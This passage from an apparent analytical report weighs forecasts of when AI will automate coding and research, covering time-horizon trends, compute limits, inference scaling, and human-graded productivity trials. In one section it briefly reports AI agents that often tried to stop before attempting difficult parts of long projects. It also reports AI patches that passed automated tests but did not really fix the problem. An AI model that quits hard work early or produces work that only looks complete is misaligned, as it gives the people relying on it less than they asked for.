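|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Every doubling takes four months | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | Mid-2029 | Late summer 2033 |

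The choice of curve also determines how far a 33-fold gap delays the forecast date: less than eight months on the accelerating curve and more than four years on the slowing one. The messiness of real work therefore matters little to a forecaster who expects acceleration but a great deal to one who expects a slowdown. The slowing curve used here is mild, because growth never stops. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling below a work-year would give no date, since it would never reach that length.

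### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 timelines model with the AI Futures Model. The horizon no longer gives the date directly. It sets a requirement, in four steps:

1. Estimate how the horizon at 80% reliability rises with effective compute, from the current doubling time and an assumption about the shape of the curve.
2. Choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
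3. Find the effective compute at which the curve reaches that horizon.
4. Simulate the growth of effective compute, including the help AI gives to its own developers, and record when it reaches the requirement.

Forecasting horizons from effective compute, instead of from dates alone, makes it possible to account for changes in what drives progress. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year while horizons double every four months. Each doubling then needs about 2.15 times as much effective compute. If growth slowed to tenfold every two years, each doubling would take eight months. Extrapolating from dates alone would miss this slowdown, as well as any speedup from AI doing research.

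The new model gave later dates than the old one, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before fully automating coding. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians have since moved much earlier.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI for Kokotajlo, superhuman coder for Lifland | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
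| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. METR's new task suite had shown faster growth, and three new models, including Opus 4.6, had continued that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one.

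The cut in doubling time mattered more than the lower requirement. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour, and going from there to three work-years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Lowering the requirement to one work-year saves about nine months, while shortening the doubling time to four months saves 19 months. With both changes, a plain exponential reaches the requirement in 44 months, in autumn 2029.

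Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, more than a year before that. The measured trend therefore accounts for only part of his forecast, and the rest comes largely from his assumptions that doublings will get shorter and that AI will speed up its own development.

### Productivity and revenue as other routes to a date

By August, the AI Futures Project had largely stopped relying on task horizons. Lifland and colleagues said the measure had huge weaknesses. They didn't know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and disagreements about the shape of the curve could lead to vastly different forecasts. They added two other measures and gave most weight to one they called coding uplift.

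Uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecast extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo thought that uplift at AI companies was about 2, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The excess therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

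With this method, the forecast date depends much less on the choice of target. In the full model, the uplift of an Automated Coder is 32 instead of 20, but using 32 delays the date by less than four months. When the target is a time horizon, forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether an Automated Coder needs one of a month or several years, a difference of about five doublings.

The new difficulty is estimating current uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in an April survey. With his other estimates unchanged, a current uplift of 4 gives a date of September 2027 and 1.04 gives spring 2030. METR can measure a horizon by running a test, but much of the evidence on uplift is people's opinions about their own productivity.

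The revenue method uses sales, which companies can count far more accurately than researchers can measure task horizons. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extended that relationship to the revenue they guessed a company would have when it reached the milestone. But a company can also earn more by moving chips from research to serving customers, or by charging a bigger markup. The guess about future revenue is also no firmer than a guess about the required horizon.

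Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from horizons, uplift and revenue. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because he chose the uncertain inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before settling on his inputs.

Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. A median of 2028 therefore applies only if governments and companies don't choose to delay the milestone. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, thought the model was too confident even under that assumption. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

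Even after the shift to uplift and revenue, the horizon remained the best record of how fast AI had improved at software tasks. But it is much better at showing how fast AI is improving than how far it still has to go. It also became harder to use when METR's tasks became too easy for AI, just as the forecasts came to depend on horizons of months or years.

### How the forecasts reached 2027

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. This means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

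The biggest reason was a METR estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. The AI 2027 scenario reaches that speedup five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

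They then estimated the new date in several ways. Extrapolating recent progress in research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. None of the simple methods they listed extrapolated METR's task horizon.

The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. It deserves less weight than the others because it is the median of a small and unusual subset of simulations, from a model whose predictions had just missed badly. The forecasters themselves were looking for what was wrong with the model. The date also depends heavily on the 1.7 figure. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If AI causes 80%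 of the increase, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.24-fold to 2.6-fold.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were catching up on evidence they should have taken into account months before. In his view, they should have believed the AI companies' public accounts of their own faster progress without waiting for METR's visit.

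Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely accepted METR's findings but became less comfortable with the conclusions others drew from them. He argued that evidence that AI speeds up AI research is not evidence about the next step, from an AI that is superhuman at research to one that is superhuman at everything. People who expect that step to take a long time usually think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which METR's report didn't address. This seems right, and it applies to the whole series of forecasts. Trends in coding and research are much better evidence for when an Automated Coder will arrive than for when transformative AI will.

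### The record so far

The forecasters have missed in both directions, sometimes within the same year.

In August 2025, after GPT-5 fell well short of the eight-hour horizon he had thought possible, Greenblatt cut his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. He predicted that horizons would double every 170 days and reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. He thought this more likely than faster growth because the gains of 2025 might have been a one-off jump when OpenAI released o3. Growth then sped up. If horizons keep growing at METR's latest rate from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they will reach two working weeks by about the end of 2026, a year ahead of his forecast.

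Cotra's record is similarly mixed. Her predictions for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark, but she expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion by December, and it reached $30.5 billion. Her January forecast for 2026, a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, was too low. She had put only a 20% chance on more than about 40 hours, but by early March she guessed that the figure would be over 100. METR later measured a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would take the horizon from 12 hours in February to about 96 by the end of December, close to her second guess. METR has no precise measurement in that range to confirm it.

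AI 2027 is the easiest forecast to grade because it contains so many specific predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated, for each numerical prediction, how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. In February 2026, they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. They averaged by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. A plain average would have given 75%. They raised their own estimate to about 75% in July, and by August it was 70 to 90%.

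The scenario was much less accurate than the average suggests on the measure closest to its main claim. At the first grading, the speedup that AI gave to software research had advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace, partly because the scenario started from too high an estimate of how much AI was already helping. The scenario also predicted that China would bring its AI companies together into one national effort by mid-2026, which apparently didn't happen, and it overestimated how many people would name AI as a top public issue. Revenue was at 80% of the predicted pace and later overtook the scenario's forecast.

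If METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress is right, the speedup from AI went from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it within a year. The two measurements are probably not both accurate, because the earlier one was largely a matter of judgement and the later one depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

In 2021, before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo also wrote a year-by-year forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten judged that someone who didn't check the publication date could mistake it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years.

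Larger groups of forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, forecasters with outstanding records gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI did it in July 2025. Forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH and FrontierMath. These errors don't show that the same groups will underestimate how quickly AI will affect the economy, because they all involve tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest, and because people tend to write about forecasts that fail dramatically.

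Opinion among people who follow AI closely has swung with the latest models. During 2025, many of them moved their forecasts later, and Wiblin made a video explaining why. New coding agents changed their minds before he could publish it, and he later called it possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". He noted that GPT-5, which many people took as a sign of slowing progress, was exactly on the existing trend.

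These swings are a reason to distrust precise dates more than the general direction. Kokotajlo's median moved more than a year later during 2025 and more than a year earlier during 2026, and in November he expected the event within 14 months. Another error of that size could double the wait, but the event would still fall within this decade. His record is therefore a stronger reason to doubt policies that depend on a 2027 date than to doubt the arrival premise.

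## Data on inputs: whether the growth can continue

METR's graph shows how fast time horizons have grown but not why, so no one can tell from it whether the growth is about to stop. That depends on what is driving the growth, which is mainly training computation, better algorithms, reinforcement learning, and the computation a model uses while answering.

### Training computation

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Most of the growth came from higher spending. In Benjamin Todd's breakdown for 80,000 Hours, spending rose 2.5-fold a year, while faster chips and chips better suited to AI each contributed a factor of 1.3.

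Developers' spending on computing was still growing quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 by Epoch AI's count. It grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, but that figure uses a slightly different measure, so it only hints at a slowdown. A leading developer can increase its own capacity faster than the total grows for a while by taking a larger share. It has room to do so because Epoch AI thinks most AI computation probably doesn't go to the most advanced models.

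Money may be the first input to slow growth in total computing capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at over $1 trillion in 2027, a rise of roughly half. If chips deliver 1.3 to 1.7 times as much useful computation per dollar each year, as Todd's breakdown implies, the 2027 budget would buy only about 2 to 2.5 times as much new capacity as the 2026 one.

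Chip factories are a harder limit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, already devotes about half of its most advanced capacity to them, so that share can only double once more. After that, increasing supply requires new factories, which need lithography machines that only one company, ASML, makes. Todd thinks that even if ASML makes as many machines as it can, world chip output might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would then grow by about 50% a year instead of tripling.

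Electricity could also run short. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would bring that to 40%. Power is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford two or three times the usual price, but the extra electricity would still require new power plants.

Data looks like less of a limit than it did in 2024, when developers worried about running out of human writing to train on. A developer can now have a model attempt 100,000 maths problems and train the next model on the attempts that reached the right answer. But good data may stay scarce for messier work.

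### Better algorithms

Todd puts the gain from better algorithms at tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, inferred a gain of 3.5-fold a year from METR's time horizons, but their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more researchers. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. No company can grow tenfold every four years for long. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips would slow the development of better algorithms as well as training.

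### What a compute slowdown would do to horizons

Whitfill and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, built their forecast on that double effect. They assumed that an AI's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithms improve at a rate set by the computation available for experiments. These assumptions lead to a simple rule:

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

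γ is the percentage by which a horizon rises when training computation rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. λ/β measures how much faster algorithms improve when computation for experiments grows faster. From 2019 to 2025, horizons and computation both grew at steady rates, so the researchers inferred that γ is constant. If so, halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of horizons.

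They checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. A single value of γ, about 0.45, fitted both families fairly well. At that value, ten times the training computation makes a horizon 2.8 times as long. But the largest models fell a little below the fitted line, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

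Whitfill and colleagues estimated future computation from OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. On these projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown. If the dip among the largest models is real, the delays are much longer, and a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

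Those dates were based on the old seven-month doubling time. The table applies the same rule to newer figures from Todd: an 80% horizon of three hours in September 2026, a doubling every four months, and computation that grows threefold a year until the slowdown and 1.5-fold a year afterwards. After the slowdown, each doubling takes nearly eleven months.

| 80% horizon | No slowdown | Slowdown from 2029 | Slowdown from 2028 |
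|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | Summer 2028 | Summer 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2031 | Late 2032 |

Faster growth before the slowdown makes a big difference, because most of the doublings then happen while computation is still plentiful. Even the latest of these dates falls within the decade.

However, the rule can't explain why horizons grew faster after 2023, because neither training computation nor spending sped up to match.

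### Ord's case that the gains were temporary

Toby Ord offered an explanation in a series of essays in late 2025. He argued that companies could increase reinforcement learning and inference (the computation a model uses while answering) enormously because they were starting from almost nothing.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the older model he assumed Anthropic had built it from. The newer model could write up to 30 times as much before answering. Ord used its scores at different output lengths to estimate how well it would do if it wrote no more than the older model. He attributed any improvement at that length to better training and the rest of the improvement to writing more.

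| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from writing more | Share from writing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, competition maths | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

A company pays to train a model once but pays for inference every time somebody uses it. Wiblin pointed out that companies could afford to go from no thinking time to one minute, but that the world didn't have enough chips to give models 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions.

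Supply has grown since then, but more slowly than demand. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that the world's chip capacity for producing tokens (the word fragments models read and write) is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Capacity for running agents grew faster, increasing 4.6-fold in the latest year, as measured by an index that also counts chips' memory and the links between them. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

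More inference can't easily replace training. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, getting the same result with a tenth of the training computation takes about 25 times as much inference.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* argues that reinforcement learning, a possible way around these costs, is very inefficient. In OpenAI's published charts, raising a competition maths score from about 20% to 80% took either 100 times as much computation for inference or about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. A model may write hundreds of pages while attempting a problem and then learn only whether the final answer was right.

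Companies could ignore this inefficiency while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. Increasing it tenfold adds 9% to the total cost if it starts at 1% of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. Ord estimated that companies had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would cost a million times as much, so he expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5.

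Ord also suspected that agents were becoming too expensive to use at their full horizons. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. If models with longer horizons keep costing more per hour, METR's trend will show what is possible well before anyone can afford it. Ord warned that he had few models to compare and that his prices for OpenAI's models were probably too high.

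### The replies to Ord

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt replied that a longer task takes more computation, just as it takes a person more hours. He argued that the important measure is the AI's cost as a share of the human cost. He suspected that this share mostly didn't rise during 2025, but he illustrated this with invented data.

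METR's published results support him. When a recent model succeeds at a task about as long as its 50% horizon, the computation costs roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and that share hasn't risen as horizons have grown. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. These figures count only successes, which are probably the cheaper attempts, but the share shows no upward trend when failures are included either.

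Ord got higher costs because he divided the budget a model needs to reach its full horizon by the length of that horizon. But that budget also has to cover much longer tasks, because occasional successes on them raise the horizon. For GPT-5, he was in effect dividing the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours.

Prices for a fixed level of ability also fall quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that they fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also found a remarkably fast fall, but they agree with Ord that much of the progress on advanced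 benchmarks required more expensive models. Some of the apparent fall may come from small models that do well on benchmarks but are less reliable elsewhere.

One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought that a large majority of the relevant gains hadn't come from more inference compute. GPT-4o levels off at tasks of about ten minutes however much text it generates, while GPT-5 can do two-hour tasks, and no practical amount of extra inference compute would close that gap.

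This doesn't quite refute Ord, who agrees that a model needs training to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. Neither works well without the other, so how to divide the credit between them is partly a matter of convention. Affordability matters more for forecasts, and Ord's critics have better evidence on it. A high price when a capability first appears could delay its wider use by a year or two, but probably not much longer.

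Ord's figure of 10,000 is also uncertain. He read it off a few points on charts whose x-axis numbers OpenAI had removed. Epoch AI notes that a newer training method improved more than twice as fast as an older one when given more computation, though in much smaller experiments. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still cheap.

### Has the faster growth begun to fade?

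Ord's view of reinforcement learning led to a testable forecast in early 2026 that growth would slow to the old rate, with horizons doubling every seven months, in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training. Even if that happened, two years of doubling at twice the old speed would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, for little extra money.

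According to Todd, reinforcement learning did take up most of training computation by October 2026, so it could grow only about as fast as the total. Yet METR's November estimate showed no sign of the predicted slowdown. The forecast covers another year, and an average over several models can hide a recent change, but the evidence so far is against the forecast.

One likely reason is that developers went back to an older method. Anthropic's Mythos was well ahead of the trend on a set of benchmarks, and Todd writes that the leading explanation is a much larger initial training run on text. Wiblin had allowed for something like this when he set out the pessimistic case in January. Companies increase one input until the returns shrink and then find another, so the overall trend can continue after the gains from each input slow. Growth could continue this way through the next year or two, but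 every method on the list uses chips, and a new method wouldn't remove the limits on chip production.

AI might offset such a shortage by speeding up its own development. In 49% of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), progress kept accelerating without more chips or researchers. The result depended mainly on how fast algorithms become more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

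## Trials and human grading: whether test results carry over to real work

If computing power and algorithms keep improving, AI will probably keep passing harder tests. But transformative AI has to do useful work, and automated scoring can't measure whether anyone would want the result. Researchers have studied this by timing people working with and without AI, and by asking people to grade what AI produces.

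### Developers who thought AI was helping

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to find out how much AI sped up experienced programmers. It recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on established open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they already meant to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. It then compared how long the tasks took with and without AI.

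METR reported in July 2025 that developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown applied to early-2025 tools and to developers who knew their projects extremely well, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed matters more today, because some forecasts rely on AI companies' staff to say how much AI speeds them up.

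METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part along with 47 new ones, and together they submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the original developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%. Neither result rules out a slowdown, since both intervals run up to 9% more time. (The 4% figure appears to be the source of the 1.04 that Kokotajlo used as a lower bound on uplift.)

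METR doesn't trust either figure, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would bar them from using it on half their tasks. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction.

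Missing tasks of this kind can hide most of an effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. Across all ten, AI saves 21.5% of the time. If the developer keeps those three out of the study, the measured saving is 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of this in the data. The speedup was 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The difference suggests that the missing tasks were ones where AI helps more, though it can't show how much more.

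Some developers also ran several AI agents at once. If a developer works on a second task while an agent does the first, the time recorded for each task no longer measures how much they get done in a day.

METR concluded that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up, and by more than the trial had measured, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is firmer, crediting newer models with "material acceleration". In a blog post, *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), METR objected to people citing the 18% as a proven productivity boost, and the objection is fair. The developers' refusal to give up AI shows that they value it, but the developers in the first trial valued it too.

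### Code that passes its tests

The slowdown of early 2025 was surprising partly because the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The AI writes a patch, meaning a change to the project's code, and a program runs tests to see whether it works. The maintainers who run such projects also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything else.

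METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

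Even with this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to add to the project. Models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't really fix the problem, while others worked but were badly written.

METR does not conclude that these models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. On the other hand, the changes were small, with the human patches in the sample averaging about 17 lines. An earlier METR comparison, on tasks that needed more than 500 lines, had also found that passing tests was a poor guide to whether code was ready to use.

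Maintainers' scores for newer models also rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, which would mean the gap was widening. The evidence for this is weak because the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that were the best available at release, and because the gap narrowed in one of the three projects.

Newer models' mistakes were less serious. Maintainers accepted nearly the same share of patches from Claude Opus 4 as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's rejected patches were rejected only for poor code quality. A company could repair such patches much more easily, and the acceptance rate alone doesn't measure that improvement.

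### Ordinary work outside software

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used human graders on a far wider range of work. They took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and wrote realistic examples for 41 language models to complete. People with experience of the work then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without editing it.

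Answers met that standard 60% of the time, and success depended only weakly on how long the task would take a person. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted, a model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length succeeds at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. With the slope typical of METR's tests, it would succeed at 17% of the longer tasks. In about half of the job families, the researchers detected no decline with task length. One possible explanation is that long tasks in these jobs contain fewer steps that depend on earlier ones, so an early mistake is less likely to ruin the rest.

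This makes time horizons a poor way to describe the results, and Mertens and colleagues put more weight on success rates. Their fitted curves imply these 50% horizons for all the models taken together:

| Required quality | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits | 60% | About 100 hours |
| As good as an average worker's | 50% | About 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | A fifth of a second |

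The curves are so flat that a ten-point drop in the success rate shortens the horizon by a factor of nearly 40. That shortened horizon is meaningless, because nobody tested tasks anywhere near that short.

The flat curves also explain why Mertens and colleagues found a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's latest 3.6. Doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about two points, so a slight improvement in a model doubles its time horizon. Progress on tasks of any given length was much slower than in METR's tests. Success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly eight points a year. On METR's trend since 2023, with a success curve of typical slope, it would rise from 60% to nearly 90% in a year.

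If the trend continues, by 2030 models will produce usable answers on 88–97% of these tasks, and better answers than an average worker's on 78–91%. The researchers consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. They left out physical work and any task for which GPT-4 judged that AI would cut the time needed by less than 10%. The model received each remaining task as a written request, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is.

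The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, sets a higher standard. It tests AI agents on whole freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent's work met that standard on 2.5% of projects. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported scores of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

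A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is strong evidence that AI is improving on more than just tests that a program can score. Results also depend heavily on what graders ask for. In 2025, AI gave usable answers to most of the written tasks in the Mertens study but failed almost every freelance project. Even the freelance projects start from a client's brief and end with a product that somebody can inspect.

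### Work that AI can check for itself

In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt set AI agents to work on two software projects that he thought would take a person between three and 30 years. He reports in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that, after he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. He estimated that public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on tasks like these, compared with about 12 hours for the best model on METR's suite at the time.

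These tasks had clear specifications, needed few new ideas and were easy to check. An agent can write a set of tests, change the program until it passes, add harder tests and continue. It still makes bad decisions, but later tests usually expose them, so they delay the project but don't ruin it. On work without such tests, the agent may never notice that it went wrong.

Easy checking therefore helps companies train a model and helps the model while it works. Greenblatt thinks the second benefit is larger. In his view, AI performs much better on tasks it can check for itself than on tasks that only the developer's scoring program can check, and the gap between those and tasks that are hard for anyone to check is smaller. If he is right, METR's horizons understate what AI can do on the work that is easiest to check and overstate what it can do on the hardest to check.

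His evidence is a handful of projects that he did not name, and he judged most of the results himself. The agents wrote poor code and often tried to stop before attempting anything difficult. He thought the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter. On an AI research problem where progress depended on finding good ideas, the agent did only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of work. Even so, these results and the strength of the newest models led him to about double his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%.

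AI can do poorly on a task even when the result is easy to check. Anyone can tell whether a machine has made a cup of coffee, but in its January 2026 note METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Tasks like this also require AI to see well and handle objects.

### Tests of judgement

Some of the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 require the judgement researchers use to decide what to study. On one of these, designing AI evaluations, models produced nothing that METR's staff found useful, but Newsroom America reports that the newest models had improved. METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" on this task a year earlier, and it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can apparently be borderline above the bar and still not be useful to METR's staff.

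In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a similar test in September, when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release. One of the five tasks in that evaluation used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Judging arguments is also part of technical research, because a researcher often has to decide whether an argument is sound before there is any experiment to settle it.

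METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based largely on a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. But METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

Nobody can yet draw a trend line through results like these, because there are only a few judgement tasks and most of the human times in METR's new suite are estimates (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". They are hard to quantify partly because human reviewers disagree. The maintainers turned down almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted, and opinions about a research idea probably vary even more.

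### Is the gap closing?

AI is getting better at almost everything that people have graded. But the gap between its performance on easy-to-check work and hard-to-check work can widen if it improves faster on the easy-to-check kind.

Greenblatt expects judgement to lag. He thinks models acquire it mainly from their initial training on text, which has improved perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, which is difficult when answers are hard to score. If horizons double every four months on easily checked work and every eight to 12 months on work that needs judgement, then after two years the first will have grown 64-fold and the second four- to eightfold, so the ratio between them will have grown eight- to 16-fold. Naam argues that something like this is happening to the work inside OpenAI and Google. However, Greenblatt thought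 that larger training runs in 2026 might bring unusually fast gains in judgement.

The Remote Labor Index suggests the opposite for work that ends in a finished product. People graded the work in both the Index and the Mertens study, and scores rose faster on the Index. The gap is probably closing quickly for products that a client can accept or reject. The only sign of progress in choosing a research question or judging an argument is METR's change from "clearly below" to "borderline above", which is too little evidence to estimate a rate.

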